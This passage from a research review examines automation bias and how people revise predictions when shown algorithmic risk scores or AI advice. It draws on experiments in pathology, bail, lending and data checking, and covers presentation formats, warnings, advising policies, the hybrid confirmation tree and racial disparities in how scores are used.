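Supervisors had to approve any decision to close a call with the mandatory label, so the 57% reflects their judgement as well as the call workers'. A correct score doesn't settle whether to investigate, because workers must also consider what the caller said and whether someone has recently visited the family. The study provides good evidence that experienced staff with access to the records did not follow faulty scores blindly. It can't show how much the records, the experience and the freedom to disagree each helped, because every worker had all three.

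### Experts with wrong advice and little time

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the specialists judged the same images again, this time with an estimate from an AI program on the screen. The program was real and was highly accurate on only about half of the images. To vary time pressure, the researchers set a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

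Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one kind of DNA test, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure. The specialists made 560 estimates with the AI's help, and in 67 of these they switched to the AI's side of 25%. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues call the share of estimates in that second group, about 7% of the 560, the rate of automation bias.

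The 7% figure understates how persuasive the wrong advice was. In many of the 560 estimates, the program was right or the specialist was already wrong, so wrong advice could not have turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. Among specialists who were right and then saw wrong advice, the share who switched to the wrong answer must have been higher than 7%.

Even so, the program made the specialists' percentages more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The two results are compatible because whether an answer is correct depends only on which side of the 25% line the estimate falls. If the true figure is 30%, moving from 26% to 24% makes a correct answer wrong, while moving from 80% to 40% cuts the error from 50 points to 10 without changing the answer.

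Time pressure did not make specialists abandon correct answers more often; they did so in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. But the countdown increased the weight they gave to the program's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48, and reduced the weight they gave to their own earlier estimate from 0.57 to 0.50. When specialists did abandon a correct answer, their new estimate was off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely, the difference in average error could easily be chance.

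A bigger weakness is that nobody judged the images twice without the program. Pathologists' estimates of tumour cells are known to be inconsistent, so some of the 38 specialists' reversals would probably have happened anyway. The weights have a similar problem, because the program's estimate and the specialist's second estimate both tend to be close to the true figure and so would be related even if she had never seen the program's. The countdown may also have made specialists' first estimates less predictive of their second ones, which would raise the program's apparent weight even if they trusted it no more than before.

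Specialists gave the program less weight when its estimate was worse than their own, but they still moved towards it. This suggests they noticed its errors only partly, at best, and the same pattern could appear if their second estimates were simply closer to the truth than their first. More experienced specialists gave the program less weight, but this doesn't mean they were better at spotting its errors, because a specialist who distrusts all of its estimates will reject good ones too.

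A meta-analysis that Rosbach and colleagues cite also found that faulty decision support made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

### When correcting an error takes work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 participants through Prolific for *Bias in the Loop*. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as the company's greenhouse gas emissions in one category in 2020. They had to say whether each figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why. Only the last seven figures counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

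Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and this made them less likely to mark figures as wrong. Beck and colleagues conclude that the extra effort led people to accept errors. But these participants also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. That is still a problem for an agency that mainly fears missed errors. Allegheny County also made disagreement take more effort when it required a supervisor's approval to close a labelled call.

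The kind of error mattered far more than the effort of correcting it:

| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip such as two digits the wrong way round | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts as emissions | 31% |

Participants could find a slip by comparing the figure with the table. To find a broken rule, they had to understand the rule, even though it was printed on every screen. They also needed specialist knowledge to recognise that one figure was correct, and only 21% accepted it. By analogy, a judge might easily see that an instrument has a defendant's age wrong but miss that it gives age too much weight.

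People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. They also rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes in a separate survey a week earlier, so the task could not have influenced the answers, but fewer than half of the participants (1,230) took that survey. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, which agrees with Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' much smaller test of early errors.

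Participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), so they don't seem to have examined the wrong ones more closely. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. In the adjusted analysis, however, slower participants missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The advice was a chatbot's factual answer rather than a risk score, so it was plainly right or wrong. The researchers chose questions that the chatbot nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of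 the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment without money at stake, access to the chatbot cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked for advice less often and were right more often, but still seldom declined to answer. Unlike Beck and colleagues' participants, who had the table in front of them, these participants had little except memory to check the advice against. They also probably had no reason to expect the chatbot to be so bad at these questions, so believing it was less careless than it looks from the results.

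### Which conditions help people catch errors?

Independent evidence appears to matter most in whether people notice a wrong score. Allegheny's call workers had the original records, and most of Beck and colleagues' participants caught errors that they could detect from the table. The people answering questions about films had no such evidence and accepted most of the chatbot's output. A file that only repeats the instrument's inputs would not give a judge the same help, because any conviction missing from the inputs would also be missing from the file.

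Evidence that an output is wrong helps only if people look at it. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, although they later said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A pilot with a possible fire has little time to investigate, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues say that the call workers had time to inspect the records. Hurried pathologists also gave the program more weight, so having more time probably helps, although Beck and colleagues' timings support this only weakly. Even people who doubt an output will sometimes accept it if rejecting it takes more work.

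The pilots' mistake also suggests that expertise alone is not a reliable safeguard. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found complacency in experts as well as novices when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports more encouraging results for experts. Of the studies it covers, nine found automation bias and four did not. All four had given experts a task from their own field, as had three others that found only weak evidence of bias. Five of the studies that found bias had used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge.

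These studies also differed in ways other than the participants' expertise. Experts working on a familiar task know what the evidence should look like, and they may also care more about the answer. Allegheny's call workers had both advantages, and they had also spent years judging calls without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who join the hotline now, and have never judged a call without the score, would do as well.

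## Are the revised predictions more accurate, and does presentation matter?

People who see a risk score usually predict better than people who don't, but worse than the score alone. In Green and Chen's June 2018 experiment, the average Brier score (higher is better here) was 0.756 for unaided participants, 0.786 for those who saw the risk score, and 0.807 for the instrument alone. Seeing the risk score closed about 59% of the gap between unaided participants and the instrument. It also reduced false alarms. With a 50% cutoff, unaided participants wrongly predicted trouble from 17.7% of the defendants who caused none, compared with 14.8% for participants who saw the risk score and 10.1% for the instrument.

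Later experiments found the same pattern. One of them, in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), repeated the two-step condition of the March 2019 study with the same 300 bail cases. The table gives average Brier scores, and its last column shows what a participant would have scored by answering 30% every time.

| Experiment | Unaided | With the score | Instrument alone | 30% for everyone |
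|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, June 2018, bail | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 | about 0.79 |
| Green and Chen, March 2019, bail | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.803 | 0.781 |
| Green and Chen, March 2019, loans | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.806 |
| Noti and Chen, bail, two-step | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.781 |

In every row, participants with the score did slightly worse than someone who answered 30% every time. That person would need to know roughly how common the outcome is, but nothing about any individual. Unaided participants in Green and Chen's bail experiments did about as well as someone who always answered 50%, which earns 0.75. Noti and Chen's unaided participants did worse than that.

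Participants may still have been able to tell defendants apart. A Brier score gets worse when people rank cases badly, but also when their estimates are too high or too low overall, which can cancel out the benefit of good ranking. But the comparison suggests that part of the improvement comes from learning how common the outcome is. A participant who expects half of all defendants to miss court or face arrest, and then sees a run of scores between 20% and 40%, can correct that belief without getting better at judging which defendants are riskier. None of these experiments compared showing people scores with telling them only the base rate.

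### How an override can be right and still cost accuracy

A participant who matched the score every time would have earned the same as the instrument. The whole shortfall in June 2018 therefore came from the 59.2% of predictions that differed from the rounded score. These predictions earned about 0.035 of a point less than the instrument's, on average.

Many of these overrides still turned out well. Suppose a judge sees a score of 30% for each of ten defendants and raises her estimate to 50%, and three of the ten are arrested, as the score predicted. Her Brier score, where higher is better, is 0.75 instead of 0.51 for each of those three and 0.75 instead of 0.91 for each of the other seven. She gains 0.72 in total on the three and loses 1.12 on the seven, a net loss of 0.04 per defendant. If she hears only about the three arrests, she may well conclude that her instincts are good. Her overrides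 would have improved her total score only if more than four of the ten had been arrested, so she needs to identify a group whose real risk is well above the score.

Of the participants who saw the score, 23.7% had a higher average than the instrument over their 25 defendants, and 64.1% had a lower one. Luck could explain most of the higher averages. By a rough calculation, someone who moved every score up or down by 15 points at random would beat the instrument over 25 defendants about a fifth of the time. Participants' descriptions of their strategies don't reveal a better method. The ten people who said they had always followed the score averaged 0.81, the nine who said they had ignored it averaged 0.77, and everyone else averaged 0.79.

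Noti and Chen use the March 2019 data to make a case for people's own judgement. In the two-step condition on bail, participants' first answers were at least as close to the outcome as the instrument's prediction 66% of the time, and strictly closer 36%. When a first answer was strictly closer, seeing the score made the final answer worse in 32% of cases. Noti and Chen conclude that constant advice is often redundant and sometimes harmful.

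However, counting how often a prediction is closer to the outcome is a poor measure of its quality. Because the instrument never predicted a risk of 0%, someone who answered 0% for every defendant would have been closer than the instrument for the 68% who caused no trouble, but would have received an average Brier score of only 0.68.

### Do people know when to rely on the score?

To override an algorithm well, a person needs some idea of how accurate she and the algorithm are. Participants in the experiments showed little sign of either. In June 2018, they rated their confidence at 3.2 out of 5 on average, and the more confident ones did slightly worse (p = 0.019). In March 2019, Green and Chen tested for a link between confidence and performance on both tasks, in each of the five conditions that showed a score. There was no positive link in any of the ten tests, and a negative one in two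 (p = 0.03 and p = 0.047). Confidence therefore seems to be a poor guide to accuracy, but the evidence that confident people do worse is weaker.

Participants' opinions of the instrument were also a poor guide to its accuracy. In June 2018, its average Brier score varied from 0.69 to 0.91 depending on which 25 defendants a participant saw, but participants didn't rate it as more accurate when it had done better. Its accuracy was hard to judge, because they never learned what the defendants went on to do. In the March 2019 Feedback condition, participants saw the outcome after each prediction, but their ratings still had no significant relationship with how well the instrument had done.

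Green and Chen also tested whether more accurate scores had more influence. In March 2019, they did in only one of the ten combinations of task and condition, loans with an explanation. More accurate scores had less influence in three of the bail conditions, and they found no relationship in the other six combinations. Green and Chen concluded that people can't be expected to notice and discount a risk score's errors, although courts that use these scores often assume they will.

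That conclusion may be correct, but this test is weak evidence for it. The test graded each score by the outcome, which doesn't show whether a risk estimate was right, so a sensible participant who gave every score the same weight would have shown no relationship either. The negative results may also have a simpler cause, which is that participants resisted low scores. If an instrument is well calibrated, a score of 10% gets an average grade of 0.91 and a score of 50% gets 0.75, so people who resist low scores will seem to resist accurate ones. Fogliato and colleagues' participants gave less weight to scores below their own estimates.

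Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) got a more favourable result in a later experiment, *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, which analysed 559 Mechanical Turk workers who each judged 30 defendants from the Broward data. In all five conditions that showed a score, the instrument had more influence on participants for whom it was more accurate. Their analysis compared participants with each other, while Green and Chen compared single predictions, and it left out the 17% of participants whose average influence was below 0 or above 1. Their participants didn't receive feedback on outcomes either, so it is unclear how they could have known that the instrument was accurate. Perhaps some participants saw more defendants with very high or very low scores, which tend to be more accurate and may also be more convincing.

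### Pre-filled answers and explanations

Presenting the score differently might help if people can't tell when to rely on it. Green and Chen compared presentations by their gain, the share of the performance gap between unaided participants and the instrument that each presentation closed. A gain of 0 means no improvement over unaided participants, and a gain of 1 means matching the instrument. The plain score had a gain of 0.464 on bail and 0.682 on loans. Asking for a prediction before showing the score raised both figures, as described earlier.

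Pre-filling the answer with the score made no significant difference to accuracy on either task. If it had led people to accept many more scores, their accuracy should have risen, because the instrument predicted better than they did. The result slightly eases the worry that people accept a default without thinking. But participants could change the answer with one click, whereas some courts require judges to justify departing from the default, which takes more effort and leaves a record.

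In March 2019, the group that saw an explanation was no more accurate than the group that saw only the score. Explanations had seemed more promising because they might stop people from double-counting facts such as a missed court date.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested two types of explanation in more detail. A factual explanation lists the facts that push a defendant's score above or below the average. A counterfactual explanation describes changes that would have led to a different result. For the 33-year-old with three earlier offences and a score of 4, one might be that the instrument would rate him high risk if he were 22 or had nine earlier offences. Participants who received counterfactual explanations saw three for each defendant.

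| What participants saw with the profile | Gain |
|---|---|
| The score only | 0.56 |
| The score and every fact that raised or lowered it | 0.54 |
| The score and the most important fact in each direction | 0.47 |
| The score and three counterfactuals that could change any fact | 0.45 |
| The score and three counterfactuals that could change only age, earlier convictions and the level of the charge | 0.38 |

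All five groups predicted better than unaided participants, but no explanation made predictions more accurate than the score alone did. Participants still rated most explanations moderately useful, and those who found them more useful did not predict better. Some complained that the counterfactuals described people quite unlike the defendant, or showed how the instrument could have produced a different result but not why it produced the one it did. Others used the counterfactuals as extra evidence. One participant usually lowered the estimate when a defendant was close to the age at which the instrument would have given a lower score.

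When the score pointed the wrong way, participants who saw the counterfactuals that could change any fact predicted better than those who saw the score alone. Yet their overall accuracy was no higher, so they must have done no better, and probably worse, when the score pointed the right way. Most likely, the explanations made people less willing to follow the score, which would improve their predictions when it was wrong even if they couldn't tell that it was. The participants also received a flat fee of $2.40, so they had no financial reason to study the explanations closely.

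Explanations seem to have equally uneven effects in other fields. *Beyond AI advice* examines 16 experimental conditions in which an AI explained its answers about skin cancer, the tone of product reviews, or whether hotel reviews were fake. It finds that the explanations did not consistently change how often people took advice or how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

### Why feedback made predictions worse

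Green and Chen intended the Feedback condition as training, but in March 2019 it produced the least accurate predictions of any screen that showed the score. On bail, its gain was only 0.011, so participants who saw every score did about as well as those who saw none. On loans, its gain was 0.327, less than half the gain from the plain score.

The damage began after the first case. On bail, 42.9% of participants matched the score in their first prediction, but only about 26% did so in the following 39. Their answers moved towards 0% and 100%, and the share of predictions at exactly 0% rose by a factor of 1.8 on bail and 2.8 on loans. Many participants seem to have concluded that their answers should be yes or no because outcomes always are. Someone who answered 30% and then learned that the defendant had come to court might have thought the right answer was 0%. But if she answers 0% for many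 defendants whose real risk is 30%, her average Brier score worsens from 0.79 to 0.70.

Lin and colleagues' participants, who had no score, predicted violent arrests much better with feedback. This is compatible with Green and Chen's result because the two studies used different outcomes and scoring. Violent arrests were rare, and Lin and colleagues' main results counted whether each estimate was on the right side of 50%, so feedback that pushed estimates towards zero corrected people's main error. Green and Chen's outcomes were more common, at 32% on bail and 26% on loans, and their Brier score heavily penalised extreme estimates that were wrong. Green and Chen didn't test grouped feedback, but an agency that wants to train staff with real outcomes might do better to report them in groups, for example by telling a judge that 12 of the 40 people she rated at 50% were arrested.

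Presentation mattered about as much as a modest change in the instrument's performance. Green and Chen estimated how much better or worse the instrument would have to perform for the plain score to match the results of each of the other screens. The difference between the best screen (predicting first) and the worst (feedback) was equivalent to a 3.4% change in the instrument's performance on bail and a 4.3% change on loans.

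### Do warnings make people more careful?

A much simpler measure is the warning that the Wisconsin Supreme Court has required with risk scores since *State v. Loomis* (2016). Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested this warning in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* by asking 878 people in the United States with jury experience to judge fifty past cases with known outcomes.

The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the likelihood of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. They also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Rewriting the warnings in plain language or adding that machine predictions have low accuracy made essentially no difference. Vaccaro's smaller 2019 experiment also found no clear benefit from a warning about possible racial bias.

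A general warning is unlikely to improve predictions, because it doesn't identify which scores are wrong. Someone who takes it seriously can only give every score less weight, and in these experiments most people already gave the score too little. A warning may still serve a legal purpose, such as making clear that the judge remains responsible.

Cognitive forcing functions, such as requiring people to answer before they see the advice, are meant to make people think about the decision themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), compared these functions with showing an explanation for the AI's recommendation. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance, but the designs people liked and trusted were not the ones that helped them most. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call Need for Cognition.

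These results may not carry over to risk scores. Reducing over-reliance helps if people often accept bad advice that they could have recognised as bad. But participants in the risk experiments lost accuracy mostly by departing from a score that was better than their own judgement.

### Showing the score only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen propose using a second algorithm, which they call an advising policy, to determine when people see the score. Participants first predict a defendant's risk from the profile alone. The advising policy then uses the profile, the score and the participant's prediction to estimate whether the score is likely to be more accurate than that prediction. If so, the participant sees the score and may revise. Otherwise, the first prediction stands.

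Noti and Chen trained the policy on the 6,250 predictions that 250 unaided participants made in the June 2018 experiment, labelling each by whether the score or the person was closer to the outcome. They recruited 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers to judge 50 defendants each, in five groups. The first group saw the score when the learned policy called for it. The second saw it every time, after predicting, the third saw it for randomly chosen defendants, and the fourth never saw it. For the fifth, a policy with access to the outcomes showed the score exactly when it was closer than the participant's first answer.

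| When participants saw the score | Average Brier score | Average influence when they saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| For randomly chosen defendants | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| For every defendant | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| When the learned policy expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| When it really was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The learned policy showed participants the score in 37% of cases, and they still predicted better than those who always saw it. The result for the randomly chosen defendants shows that withholding the score does not help in itself, so the policy must have selected the cases fairly well. Its gain, calculated as before, was about 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the group that always saw the score. The 0.61 closely matches the 0.603 that Green and Chen found in 2019 for the same two-step condition on bail.

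The score influenced people far more when they saw it less often. Even in the random group, its influence was 0.77, more than twice the 0.32 in the group that saw it every time. Within the random group, participants who happened to see fewer scores also gave each one more weight. This is good evidence because chance determined how many scores each person saw, although the correlation was modest (−0.29). Noti and Chen call the greater influence of rarer scores the scarcity effect, and suggest that people get used to advice that is always there. The effect gives another reason why the influence figures from different experiments disagree.

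Noti and Chen also claim that people helped by the policy performed as well as the instrument, which overstates their performance. They still did worse on the Brier score, at 0.781 compared with 0.801. They did better only on a linear score, 1 minus the distance between the prediction and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes that a defendant's risk is 30% can expect to score 0.58 by answering 30% and 0.70 by answering 0%. Participants with the learned policy answered 0% in 11% of their predictions, while none of the instrument's estimates were 0%.

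The policy also changed which mistakes people made. If any prediction above 30% counts as high risk, false alarms fell from 38% in the group that always saw the score to 23% with the learned policy. But the share of real violators whom participants rated as low risk rose from 42% to 51%. The training labels may explain this increase. Most defendants commit no violation, so a very low first answer is usually closer to the outcome than the score is, and a policy trained on such comparisons learns not to show the score after a low answer. Labels based on how much accuracy the score would add on average might avoid this problem.

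The 0.825 in the last row, which is better than the instrument's own result, needs similar caution. Noti and Chen present it as the potential for improvement, but it comes from a policy that used advance knowledge of who would be arrested. A better policy without that knowledge could narrow the gap, but much of the gap depends on chance events that no algorithm could predict.

### Combining separate judgements instead of giving advice

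People with advice also do worse than the algorithm in tasks other than risk prediction. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis in which AI agents find studies as they appear and extract their results, gives a larger shortfall of 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The two intervals overlap too much to show that the shortfall has grown.

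Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The risk experiments fit this pattern, since the instrument was more accurate than nearly all the groups that used it. One possible reason is that more accurate people are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. People who are less accurate than the AI would often do best to accept its answer, but few do so consistently.

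*Beyond AI advice* (2026), by Berger, Analytis, Satopää and Kurvers, tests an alternative that doesn't require anyone to judge the advice. They call it the hybrid confirmation tree, and it works as follows:

1. A person answers yes or no without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI answers the same question separately.
3. If the two agree, their answer is final.
4. If they disagree, a second person answers, again without any influence from the AI, and that answer is final.

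The result is always the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first two votes differ. Suppose each person is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The procedure reaches the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person is right: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108.
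- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person is right: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.168.

Together these give the hybrid confirmation tree an accuracy of 69.6%. Across ten datasets, most of them about medical diagnosis or false information, people who were given an AI's advice and disagreed with it adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. In the example, a person with these habits would be right 65.9% of the time, which is better than working alone but worse than the hybrid confirmation tree. Accepting the AI's answer every time would give 70%.

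People showed some ability to recognise bad advice, since they adopted right answers more often than wrong ones (34% compared with 20%). They lost accuracy mainly because they seldom changed their minds. In the same ten datasets, a second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right. But second people rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of the disagreements in which it was wrong, partly because people and AI systems tend to find the same cases difficult. The hybrid confirmation tree was therefore more accurate than advice when the AI was right, by about 10 percentage points, and less accurate when it was wrong, by about 12. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

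One of the ten datasets came from Fogliato and colleagues' re-arrest experiment. Berger and colleagues took the first yes/no answers of the 271 participants in the two-step group, kept the 1,983 offenders whom at least two participants had judged, and worked out the result for every possible pair of participants, without recruiting anyone to break ties. They then compared these results with the answers participants gave after seeing the score.

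The hybrid confirmation tree was more accurate by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 7.1). It needed a second person for 38% of offenders. Its advantage was 11.5 points when the first person was in the least accurate third of participants, 3.2 points for the middle third and 0.4 points for the most accurate third, where it could easily be zero. These differences probably overstate the role of skill, because each participant judged only 25 offenders in this part of the experiment and luck strongly affected which third they fell into.

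The first answers were also not completely independent of the instrument, because participants had seen its scores for earlier offenders and may have learned from them. Even with the improvement, people still seem to have been less accurate than the instrument, which was correct for 67% of these offenders. Across the two-step group, participants were right 57.6% of the time after seeing the score. If they did about as well on these offenders, the hybrid confirmation tree was right about 63% of the time.

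The procedure has limits that would matter more in a court. It works with yes/no answers, so it can't give a judge the finer estimate that bail and sentencing often need. It also depends on people who are reasonably accurate on their own. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, unaided people were right only 51% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and its accuracy rate did 6 points better than the hybrid confirmation tree. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) also identify conditions in which the procedure does worse than both the AI alone and a majority vote of people.

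When the first person and the instrument agree, no second judge reviews the case, even if both are wrong. In Tan and colleagues' analysis of the Broward data, COMPAS and the majority of online workers were both wrong about 18.9% of defendants.

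## Does the race or income of the person assessed change how the score is used?

Average accuracy can improve while one group benefits less than another. Many developers leave race out of their instruments so that two defendants with the same record get the same score. But the judge still decides how much weight to give each score, and she may take a high score more seriously when the defendant is Black.

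Suppose a Black defendant and a white defendant have identical records. Without a score, judges put both at 30%. The instrument gives both a score of 50%, but its influence is 0.7 for the Black defendant and 0.5 for the white one:

- Black defendant: 30 + 0.7 × (50 − 30) = 44%
- White defendant: 30 + 0.5 × (50 − 30) = 40%

The judges made the same prediction for both men before seeing the scores, and the instrument gave both the same score, yet the judges' final prediction is 4 points higher for the Black defendant. If the court jails everyone above 42%, only he goes to jail. Checking the instrument's scores would not reveal the problem. Green and Chen call such differences "disparate interactions."

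Giving a score more weight can help a defendant when the score is low. If the score had been 10%, the same calculation would have put the Black defendant at 16% and the white defendant at 20%. A group is disadvantaged when people give extra weight to its high scores but not to its low ones, so researchers analyse high and low scores separately.

### High scores had more influence when the defendant was Black

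Before their June 2018 experiment, Green and Chen predicted that participants would use the score in this way. They showed each defendant's race in the profile, because judges know it, but did not use it to calculate the score.

| June 2018 | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence when the score was above the unaided average | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Influence when the score was below the unaided average | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
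| Predictions above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Predictions matching the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Predictions below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |
| Average deviation from the score | +2.4 points | −0.2 points |

Participants matched the score equally often for Black and white defendants. When they departed from it, they were more likely to predict a higher risk than the score for Black defendants and a lower risk for white ones.

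The difference in influence is imprecisely estimated (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.25, p = 0.02) and small in percentage points. High scores exceeded the average unaided prediction by about 11 points for both groups. Seeing them raised predictions by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a difference of 1.2 points that was not significant (p = 0.076). The difference was significant (p = 0.003) when Green and Chen counted every prediction separately instead of averaging them by defendant, but that method overstates the evidence because one worker's 25 predictions are not independent.

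Green and Chen also grouped defendants by how far the risk score exceeded the average prediction people made without seeing it. The score's influence differed by race only where that gap was about 10 points.

Seeing the score made predictions more accurate for both Black and white defendants. It closed 58.7% of the accuracy gap between unaided participants and the instrument for Black defendants, and 59.7% for white defendants. It also reduced false alarms for both groups by almost the same share of the possible improvement. But participants who saw the score still had a much higher false alarm rate for Black defendants. They wrongly predicted trouble from 18.3% of the Black defendants who caused none, compared with 9.0% of the white defendants. The rate was also higher for Black defendants when participants had no score, and in the instrument's own predictions.

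Participants could not tell how fair the instrument was. The difference between its false alarm rates for Black and white defendants depended on which 25 people a participant saw, but participants' fairness ratings were not significantly related to that difference.

### Counting earlier convictions twice

Some of this disparity can arise without anyone thinking about race. Participants tended to predict a higher risk than the score for defendants with longer records, although the score already reflected those records. In the data that Green and Chen used to build the instrument, Black defendants had an average of 4.3 prior arrests and white defendants had 3.1. Someone who added one point to the score for each prior arrest would add an average of 4.3 points for Black defendants and 3.1 for white defendants, even if the file didn't mention race.

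Green and Chen's analysis supports this explanation. Once they controlled for defendants' age, charge and record, race was not significantly related to how far participants departed from the score. But double-counting does not fully explain the difference in influence. When the score was above the unaided average, it had more influence if the defendant had more prior convictions, and also if the defendant was Black.

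Deviation is the weaker evidence of disparate interactions, because it also reflects what people thought before they saw the score. Suppose a Black defendant and a white defendant both have a score of 40%, and a prejudiced judge first predicts 60% for the Black defendant and 50% for the white one. After seeing the score, she moves halfway to it each time, ending at 50% and 45%. Her deviations differ by race, at +10 and +5 points, although the score had an influence of 0.5 on both predictions. The gap between her predictions also fell from 10 points to 5.

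### Which presentation reduced the disparity?

In March 2019, Green and Chen looked for the same pattern on the five bail screens that showed a score. They could not do this for loans because the loan data did not record race. When the score was above the unaided prediction, it had more influence for Black defendants on all five screens, and the difference was significant on three:

| March 2019, bail | Difference in influence (Black minus white) | Difference in average deviation |
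|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.38 | 2.3 points |
| Score, then the real outcome | 0.38 | 4.1 points |
| Participant predicts first | 0.07 | 0.6 points |

On the other two screens, with the pre-filled answer and the explanation, the difference in influence could have been due to chance. When the score was below the unaided prediction, it had more influence on predictions about white defendants on every screen. That difference was statistically significant only when participants predicted first, and it was small, at 0.05.

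With the plain score, the influence of high scores was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, which would mean that participants almost ignored high scores for the white defendants. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.54 that Green and Chen found for white defendants nine months earlier, using the same presentation and nearly the same task. The 0.12 is probably based on few defendants, since only 122 of the 300 were white and the calculation left out those whose score was close to or below the unaided average. The influence ratio is also unreliable for small gaps. The direction of the disparity is therefore more believable than its size.

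Predicting first produced the smallest disparity, but some of the drop from 0.38 to 0.07 may come from the different starting point Green and Chen used to calculate influence on that screen. The difference in deviation, which they calculated the same way on every screen, was also smallest when people predicted first. This doesn't prove that predicting first made people fairer, because anything that brings people closer to the score leaves less room to deviate from it for either group.

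On average, participants who saw an explanation still predicted risks above the score for Black defendants and below it for white defendants, even though an explanation might have discouraged double-counting.

Few participants mentioned race when describing how they made their predictions. On the bail task, 4.4% said they had taken it into account, and 2.2% said they had deliberately ignored it. Those who used it thought it would make their predictions more accurate.

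### A later experiment that did not find the effect

Fogliato and colleagues tested for disparate interactions in their 2021 experiment and found that the score influenced people's predictions about equally for Black and white offenders. This was also true when they looked only at cases where the score was higher than people's own estimates, which is where Green and Chen had found the disparity.

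The researchers calculated influence both from each participant's own first answer in the two-step group and from average estimates for each offender, much as Green and Chen had done in 2018. The comparison of averages could easily have missed a modest effect, because the experiment produced only about eight predictions per offender and the researchers accepted averages based on as few as three.

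The studies may disagree partly because they used different thresholds for statistical significance. Green and Chen's 2018 result, at p = 0.02, would not have met Fogliato and colleagues' threshold of 0.001. Fogliato and colleagues do not report the score's influence for each race, so their result can't rule out a small difference.

How the score was presented also matters. The more precise of Fogliato and colleagues' two comparisons used the two-step group, who predicted before seeing the score, and Green and Chen found the smallest disparity when people predicted first. If the true difference in that design is about 0.07, the two experiments' results are much closer than they first appear. But Green and Chen's difference of 0.07 was highly significant (p < 0.0001) with about 7,400 predictions, and Fogliato and colleagues had about 6,800 from their two-step group. They might well have detected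 an effect of the same strength, although their 1% slider may have made the influence figures noisier.

The two instruments also handled race differently:

| | Green and Chen | Fogliato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Race in the profile | Yes | Yes |
| Race used to calculate the score | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Missed court date or new arrest before trial | New arrest within three years of release |
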